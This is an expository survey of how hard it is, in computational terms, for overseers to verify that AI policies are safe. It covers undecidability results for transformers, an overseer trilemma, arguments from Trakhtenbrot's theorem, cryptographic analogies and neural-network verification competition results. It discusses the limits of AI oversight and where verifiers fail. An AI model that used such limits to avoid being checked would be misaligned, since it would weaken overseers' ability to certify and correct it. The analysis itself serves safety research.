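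With unbounded precision, attention can count exactly. Average-hard attention divides its weight equally among all the tokens with the best score, which gives it the proportion of each symbol in the text. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) reports that whether such a network accepts at least one text is undecidable, even without position encodings, because the symbol counts in a text can represent a solution to a polynomial equation. For example, a network could accept a text with p a's and q b's only if p² = 2q² + 1, which is true of "aaabb". No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, so none can decide whether an arbitrary network of this kind accepts at least one text.

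Bergsträßer and colleagues cite a similar result for softmax attention with unbounded precision. *The Counting Power of Transformers* cites one for C-RASP, a language of counting programs that matches a class of softmax transformers whose precision is fixed except in the attention computation. Exact attention sums can therefore be enough to make the question undecidable.

| Model of the policy | Inputs to consider | Difficulty | Main cause |
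|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial-time policy | one given input | polynomial time | none: the overseer runs it |
| Polynomial-time policy | all inputs of n bits | NP-complete | number of inputs |
| Transformer encoder | up to n tokens, with n in binary | NEXP-complete | compact description of the limit |
| Unique hard attention, fixed precision | any length | EXPSPACE-complete | small networks that require enormous texts |
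| Transformer encoder, logarithmic precision | any length | undecidable | length and precision together |
| Turing machine | one given input | undecidable | unlimited running time |

For the transformers in the table, verification can be undecidable only when text length is unlimited and precision grows. With fixed precision, if any bad text exists, the shortest one falls within a computable length limit, so it is enough to check every text up to that limit. With limited length, there are only finitely many texts to check, however precise the arithmetic.

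### The trilemma of soundness, completeness and tractability

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) combines some of these results into a trilemma. An overseer is sound if it never certifies an unsafe system, complete if it certifies every safe one, and tractable if it runs in time polynomial in the system's size. Agarwal argues that an overseer can have any two of these properties but not all three. For example, an exact solver such as Reluplex is sound and complete but not tractable, while an overseer that approves everything is complete and tractable but not sound.

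For policies with bounded inputs, the trilemma restates the fact that verification is coNP-complete. An overseer with all three properties would always give the right answer in polynomial time, which is impossible if P differs from NP. For Turing-complete systems, Rice's theorem rules out an overseer that is sound, complete and always reaches a verdict, however slow it is. Agarwal accepts that language models with fixed context windows and finite precision are not Turing-complete, so only the NP-hardness result applies to them.

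Agarwal also gives a second argument, which is supposed to hold even if P equals NP. A tractable overseer can test only polynomially many inputs, and some safe system and some unsafe system will agree on all of them. In the paper's example, each system outputs 1 on every number between 0 and 1 that is above its threshold, and a system is safe if its threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same outputs in testing unless a test falls between those values.

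The second argument works against an overseer that can only run tests. But Agarwal defines the overseer as an algorithm that receives the system itself, and an overseer that can read the threshold doesn't need tests. If P equalled NP, an overseer with the weights could check ReLU networks in polynomial time. The second argument therefore adds nothing for overseers that can inspect the system.

The paper's experiment tests whether the output of a network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs stays at or above 0.5 across a square. A fast method that calculates a range for each neuron certified this for boxes covering up to 49% of the square but reached no verdict at 64%. Agarwal takes this as confirmation of the trilemma. However, each ReLU switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so an overseer can settle the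 question exactly by checking the corners of each piece. Melo and colleagues suggest this kind of enumeration as an alternative to trying every input. The experiment failed to reach a verdict because of the fast method it used, not because of any barrier that the theorem describes.

### The argument from Trakhtenbrot's theorem

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* argues, against Melo and colleagues, that restricting AI to finite, halting machines does not make safety verifiable. It relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide for every first-order sentence whether it is true in all finite structures. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, such as towns joined by one-way roads. A first-order sentence is a claim about those objects, such as "every town has a road to another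 town".

In the proof, the objects are moments of time and cells of a tape, and the sentence describes a halting run of a Turing machine. The sentence is true in some finite structure exactly when the machine halts. The paper concludes that an overseer can check any one finite system by exhaustive search, but no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations.

The theorem is correct, but applying it to "all finite configurations" brings back the unlimited size that Melo and colleagues had removed, because there is no largest finite configuration. If the overseer considers only configurations up to the size of an actual data centre, the question is decidable again.

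The paper replies that a self-modifying system could turn into any configuration, but this is true only if the system can keep acquiring memory without limit. A system that rewrites its code within b bits of memory still has at most 2^b states. The paper also has a theorem that no algorithm can predict in general whether a safety property will survive the next self-modification. Its proof applies Rice's theorem to unrestricted Turing machines, so it also assumes unlimited memory.

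The paper adds that checking even a single fixed structure can be PSPACE-hard in the worst case. Since the structure is fixed, the hardness must come from increasingly long specifications, so the result implies little about how hard it is to check one system against one specification.

### Which assumptions deployed systems meet

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* points out that a deployed language model might never produce the token that ends its reply, so providers make it halt by cutting the reply off after a fixed number of steps. An agent that calls the model in a loop loses this guarantee unless the loop has its own limit, such as a step counter. The limit also has to be low enough to be useful. A machine with a million bits of memory has 2^1,000,000 states, which is too high a limit, and the paper suggests one more like 2^80. At a billion steps a second,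 even 2^80 steps would take 38 million years, far longer than any real agent is allowed to run.

These models also have fixed context windows and number formats, so the undecidability proofs for transformers don't apply to them. The EXPSPACE result fits them poorly because it depends on bad inputs vastly longer than the network's description, while in practice the description is much longer than the inputs. GLM-4.5 has 355 billion weights, so even a million-token prompt would be a short witness by comparison. As long as inputs stay this short relative to the network across a family of models, finding a bad prompt is in NP and certifying that none exists is in coNP.

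Agents with lasting memory are harder to verify. If an agent can store b bits of notes between messages and runs indefinitely, the shortest series of messages that leads to a forbidden output may be as long as about 2^b messages, which is too long to serve as a witness. Deciding whether such a series exists is PSPACE-complete, because the overseer has to determine whether a bad state is reachable among 2^b possible states. If the total number of messages is limited to a polynomial in the size of the system, the problem is back in NP.

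Großmann cites the results for ReLU networks, unique hard attention and Turing-complete systems together as evidence against general guarantees of alignment, but notes that they don't make every restricted system hard to verify. Verifying a simple ReLU network and verifying a modern language model with a fixed window are both in coNP. The results that put verification in higher classes rely on assumptions that such a language model doesn't meet, so they don't show that it is harder to verify, in the sense of complexity theory, than the ReLU network.

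## What asymptotic hardness says about a network of fixed size

Hardness results describe how the computation a task requires grows with the length of the input, but a deployed network is a single finite circuit with a maximum input length. Either some prompt makes GLM-4.5 produce a forbidden output or none does, so either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" gives the right answer. Every such question about a fixed network therefore has a constant-time algorithm. NP-completeness concerns an infinite set of questions and implies nothing about any one of them. On this view, "polynomial" and "exponential" describe a hypothetical family of ever larger networks.

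Modelling a person as a polynomial-time machine has the same weakness. A commenter in an online discussion of AI debate pointed out that people can solve small SAT formulas but can't multiply a trillion numbers. Complexity classes describe how the time and memory needed grow with input size, whereas people run out of both at particular sizes.

The objection is mathematically correct, but an overseer has to identify the correct program, and knowing that one exists is not enough. Another commenter gave the example of printing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A program that already contains the proof can print it in constant time, but that doesn't help someone looking for a proof. The constant can also be enormous, as it is for an overseer that tries every possible prompt.

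### Growth rates as a guide to larger models

Exhaustive testing shows why growth rates are useful. Suppose an overseer needs a microsecond to run a network on one input and must try every input of L bits.

| L | One machine | A million machines |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18 minutes | a thousandth of a second |
| 40 | 13 days | 1 second |
| 50 | 36 years | 19 minutes |
| 60 | 37,000 years | 13 days |
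| 80 | 38 billion years | 38,000 years |

If the computation an overseer needs doubles with each added bit of input, a million times more hardware lets it handle only about 20 more bits. If the computation grows as n², where n is the input length, the same hardware allows inputs a thousand times longer. Growth rates therefore help predict whether an overseer that can handle today's model will be able to handle the next one, as long as the next model is a larger version of the same design.

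The prediction can fail if the constants are unusual. An algorithm that takes 2^(n/1000) steps is exponential and one that takes n^30 steps is polynomial, but the exponential one is faster for all input lengths from a few bits to about 570,000 bits. Most algorithms in use have milder constants, but the theorems don't guarantee that.

### Costs at one size

Cryptographers face the same objection, since a bank protects its messages with keys of a fixed length. They answer it by stating how secure a scheme is at that length. In concrete security, a scheme is (t, ε)-secure if no attack of at most t steps beats guessing by more than ε. A scheme has k bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2^k steps.

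RSA encryption depends on the difficulty of factoring a number N that is the product of two large primes. The best published method for classical computers is the number field sieve, which takes about

exp(1.923 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3))

steps, apart from a correction that matters less as N grows. This is more than any polynomial in the number of digits but less than an exponential. With a formula of this kind, *New RSA number factored* rates an 862-bit key at 74 bits of security. The same calculation gives about 110 bits for a 2,048-bit key.

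Public factoring records can be used to check the formula. The record stood at 829 bits from 2020 until September 3, 2026, when Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, announced the factors of an 862-bit number. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) reports factoring an 896-bit number with Anthropic's Claude on September 19. *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* (Hall) reports that Emmanuel Thomé, who worked on the 829-bit record, expected the 862-bit number to take roughly three times as much computation. The formula gives 2.6 times as much computation for that step and another factor of 2.6 for the step from 862 to 896 bits.

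Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, reports that the 896-bit record took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which implies about 1,100 GPUs. By the formula, a 1,024-bit number is about 30 times harder, so the same machines would need ten months. Google DeepMind's AI agents have since found two ways to reduce the resources needed to attack 1,024-bit keys, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks the records, estimates that a 2,048-bit key, the usual minimum today, is 3.5 × 10^10 times harder to factor than the 896-bit number. At the speed of the September record, that would take about a trillion GPU-years.

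The 2026 records came from adapting the existing sieve to GPUs, which did not change its growth rate. An asymptotic formula can't predict such gains, so cryptographers keep measuring. Nadia Heninger, a member of the team behind the 829-bit record, told SciTechDaily that regular records are necessary to update the recommended key sizes.

Verifying a network of fixed size can be as hard as factoring a number of fixed size. RSA-2048 is a public challenge number whose two 1,024-bit prime factors nobody has published. A ReLU network can be built to read two 1,024-bit numbers and output 1 if their product is RSA-2048 and the first number is below some threshold. Long multiplication takes about a million single-bit products and a million small adders, so a few million neurons are enough. An overseer that could decide whether any input makes this network output 1 could find the smaller prime by testing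 roughly a thousand thresholds, each chosen to halve the remaining range. If each test took an hour, the search would take about six weeks.

These networks are finite, and an answer exists for each, but no published method finds all the answers in a feasible time. Like the SAT networks in the introduction, these networks are built by hand, so they don't show that trained networks are hard to verify.

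Asymptotic theorems about policies can also be restated in concrete terms. Fortnow's proof turns a model into a test for pseudorandom text, and running the test takes about as much computation as running the model once. Suppose the text has 100,000 one-bit tokens, the model uses as much computation as GLM-4.5, or about 2^54 multiplications, and it never gives a token a probability below 2^−104. Its loss on any such text is then at most 10.4 million bits. Suppose also that no test using this much computation can distinguish a pseudorandom generator's output from random bits with an advantage above 2^−60. If the model fits the generator's output at least as well as uniform guessing does, its divergence from uniform guessing, KL(U‖μ), is at most 10.4 million × 2^−60, or about 10^−11 bits.

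For a good generator with a 128-bit seed, 2^−60 is a cautious figure, since trying 2^54 seeds would find the right one with a probability of only 2^−74. But nobody can prove that no better attack exists. The restated theorem therefore still depends on an unproved assumption about the generator, even though it applies to one model at one length.

### What verifiers manage in practice

NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, so the difficulty of verifying trained networks is an empirical question. Much of the evidence comes from an annual competition between verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. Each instance consists of a network, a property to check and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a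 wrong answer.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs covered | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | ranges of five measurements | 186 of 186 |
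| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | boxes in a 30-dimensional space | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Random logical formulas written as networks | 100 to 35,000 | all assignments to up to 100 variables | 100 of 100 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | small changes to one image | 18 of 18 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with mostly one-bit weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | small changes to one image | 36 of 45 |
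| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | small changes to one image | 123 of 200 |

*Reluplex* was tested on the collision-avoidance networks in 2017. Verification then took between seconds and days per property, and some runs never finished. The 2026 competition allowed just under two minutes, and three tools settled every instance. Algorithms and hardware had improved in the meantime, although P versus NP was still unresolved.

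The formula networks use essentially the same translation from SAT as the introduction. Four tools solved every instance, even though trying all 2^100 assignments to 100 variables would be infeasible. This doesn't contradict NP-completeness, because the formulas are random and 100 variables are few for a modern solver. Random formulas with three variables per clause tend to be hardest at a little over four clauses per variable, and dedicated SAT solvers can handle several hundred variables even at that ratio.

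The number of parameters doesn't reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every instance for a network with 138 million parameters, but only 62% of those for transformers with fewer than 80,000. Attention multiplies computed values and applies a softmax, and both are harder to bound than ReLUs. Another tool, ACT, reported all 200 transformer instances as safe. Ladner and colleagues caution that this benchmark may not expose unsound tools, because its designers removed most instances that had counterexamples. A tool that reported every instance as safe, even the unsafe ones, could therefore score well.

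The success rates also depend on which instances the designers chose. Some designers removed easy instances, and time limits exclude properties that would take days. Konstantin Kaulen used a less selective sample, running α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Only 5% of the 60,000 runs timed out. But the classifiers had been trained in a way that makes networks easier to verify, so ordinary classifiers might do worse.

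Frontier language models are much further from being verified than their size suggests. GLM-4.5 has about 2,600 times as many parameters as VGGNet-16, but the properties to be verified differ even more. The competition's tools check a network's behaviour either over a wide range of values for a few input variables, as with the aircraft networks, or over a tiny neighbourhood of one large input, as with the images. A safety guarantee for a chatbot would have to cover a wide range of very long inputs.

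The sentence classifiers come closest to language. One decides whether a user is asking if the chatbot is human, and the other handles medical queries. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which are the classifier's only input. The tools verify the classifier, which has 128 ReLUs, for all points in a box around a sentence and its paraphrases. They don't verify the language model that produces the numbers, so they can't guarantee that a new paraphrase will fall inside the box.

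An overseer that can only run tests would have to try every text up to the length limit, whatever that limit is, and this holds without any hardness assumption. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) concludes that practical verification needs a set of inputs with a compact description, such as all texts that follow a certain pattern, so that the overseer can reason about the whole set at once.

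### Fixed-parameter tractability

Parameterised complexity helps explain how tools can succeed on problems that are hard in general. It measures running time in terms of the input size n and a second quantity k, which describes some feature of the instance. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if some algorithm solves it in at most f(k)·n^c steps, where f is any computable function and c is a constant that doesn't depend on k. With k = 10 and n = 1,000, an algorithm that takes 2^k·n steps needs about a million. A running time of n^k is also polynomial for any fixed k, but here it is 10^30 steps, and it does not count as fixed-parameter tractable.

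For ReLU networks, one useful parameter is the number of unstable neurons. A ReLU is stable if its input keeps the same sign throughout the region the overseer is checking. For x between 0 and 2, ReLU(x − 3) is always 0 and ReLU(x + 1) is always x + 1, so both are stable. ReLU(x − 1) is unstable because its input changes sign at x = 1. k unstable ReLUs have at most 2^k combinations of on and off, and a linear program can check each combination for a bad input in polynomial time. With 20 unstable ReLUs, the overseer needs at most about a million linear programs, regardless of how many stable ones the network has.

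Tools such as α,β-CROWN usually need far fewer. They calculate rough bounds on the output, and if the bounds are inconclusive, they split one unstable neuron into its two cases and try again. They stop exploring a branch once its bounds rule out a bad input. The Relusplitter benchmark tests this method by rewriting a network as an equivalent one with more unstable neurons. α,β-CROWN still settled all 120 instances, but PyRAT, which came third overall, settled only 78%. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore differ in how hard they are to verify.

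*A Note On Tractability and AI* (2013) argues that a running time exponential in a parameter is acceptable when the parameter is sure to be small. Across all possible prompts, a language model probably has many unstable neurons, because different prompts switch different neurons on. But an impossibility proof against polynomial-time overseers doesn't rule out an overseer whose running time is exponential only in some quantity that training happens to keep small. Ruling it out requires a proof that the problem stays hard when that quantity is small.

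### The same dispute about human minds

Cognitive scientists have already debated whether polynomial time is the right model of a finite system. The tractable cognition thesis holds that computational tractability constrains what human minds can do. Its supporters adopted asymptotic arguments because brains are finite and have limited resources, although finiteness is an objection to such arguments about networks. Many researchers took "tractable" to mean "computable in polynomial time", a version known as the P-Cognition thesis.

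In *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008), Iris van Rooij argues that the P-Cognition thesis may be so strict that it leads researchers to reject true theories of the mind. She proposes that cognitive capacities need only be fixed-parameter tractable. She later co-wrote the claimed proof that human-like AI is unlearnable.

Suppose a host wants to remove as few people as possible from a guest list so that no two remaining guests are feuding. This problem is NP-hard, but it is easy if removing a few people is enough. One of the two people in each feud has to go, so the host can try removing each of them and then move on to the next remaining feud. If ten removals are enough, there are at most 1,024 sequences of choices, even for a list of a thousand guests. A theory that people solve this problem exactly would violate the P-Cognition thesis if P differs from NP, but it could still be true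 of people whose guest lists contain few feuds.

*Tractability and the computational mind* reviews evidence from how people learn categories, interpret sentences and reason about other people. It describes several cases in which the P-Cognition thesis fails and the fixed-parameter version holds, and a case of social reasoning in which the difficulty people experience does not match the complexity of the task. A finer complexity class therefore fits human performance better, but not in every case. The same may be true of overseers, which is a reason to measure their performance as well as classify their task.

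### What happens if an assumption falls

A conditional theorem is only as secure as its assumption, both at a fixed size and in the limit. If factoring is hard, one-way functions exist, because multiplying two large primes is easy and recovering them from the product is not. If one-way functions exist, P differs from NP, because an algorithm that solved every problem in NP quickly could invert every such function. Nobody has proved the converse of either implication.

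A fast factoring algorithm would undermine only the results that assume factoring is hard, such as the result that logarithmic-depth circuits are not efficiently learnable. One-way functions could still exist, and P could still differ from NP.

Lattice cryptography put this distinction to a real test in November 2026. Its security rests on problems such as finding a very short vector in a regular grid of points with hundreds of dimensions. On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on results that an internal Claude model had found. The main result is a quasi-polynomial-time quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices with extra algebraic structure. The Record reported in *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) that three of the papers support the security of some kinds of lattice systems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel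 of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the algorithm does not break the US lattice-based standards, although it expects the attack to improve.

The algorithm weakens one family of assumptions, and only against quantum computers. Other candidate one-way functions, including ciphers such as AES and functions based on lattices without the extra structure, don't depend on those problems. Leonid Levin constructed a function that is one-way if any one-way function exists, so proving that none exist would require breaking that function and every other candidate.

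An asymptotic breakthrough may have little effect at a given size. A quasi-polynomial running time such as 2^((log₂ n)²) grows much more slowly than 2^n, but at n = 1,024 it is already 2^100 steps. Cryptographers have to work out a new algorithm's actual running time separately for each key size.

The status of factoring is less clear. Nobody has published a polynomial-time factoring algorithm for classical computers, but in November Aaronson, citing several sources, said that OpenAI or Anthropic might have found one. According to BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026), a likely source of the rumour was a set of papers from Google Research. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the security company Ledger, said that these papers only prove the running time of the existing sieve without relying on unproven assumptions. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency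 confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that separate, unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use had led US officials to urge a faster switch to new systems, though the officials saw no immediate and widespread threat.

P versus NP was still open in late November 2026, according to a Yam News report on the Millennium Prize problems. Eisele mentions a recent proof by a Claude research model that separates VP, an algebraic counterpart of P, from another class. VP consists of polynomials that small circuits of additions and multiplications can compute. Such a separation does not by itself show that P differs from NP.

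A proof that P equals NP would rule out one-way functions and remove the basis for most of the verification results in this field. Whether overseers could use the proof would depend on the algorithm. An algorithm that took n^100 steps would need 2^1,100 steps for a 2,048-bit input, far more than the number field sieve needs to factor a number of that length.
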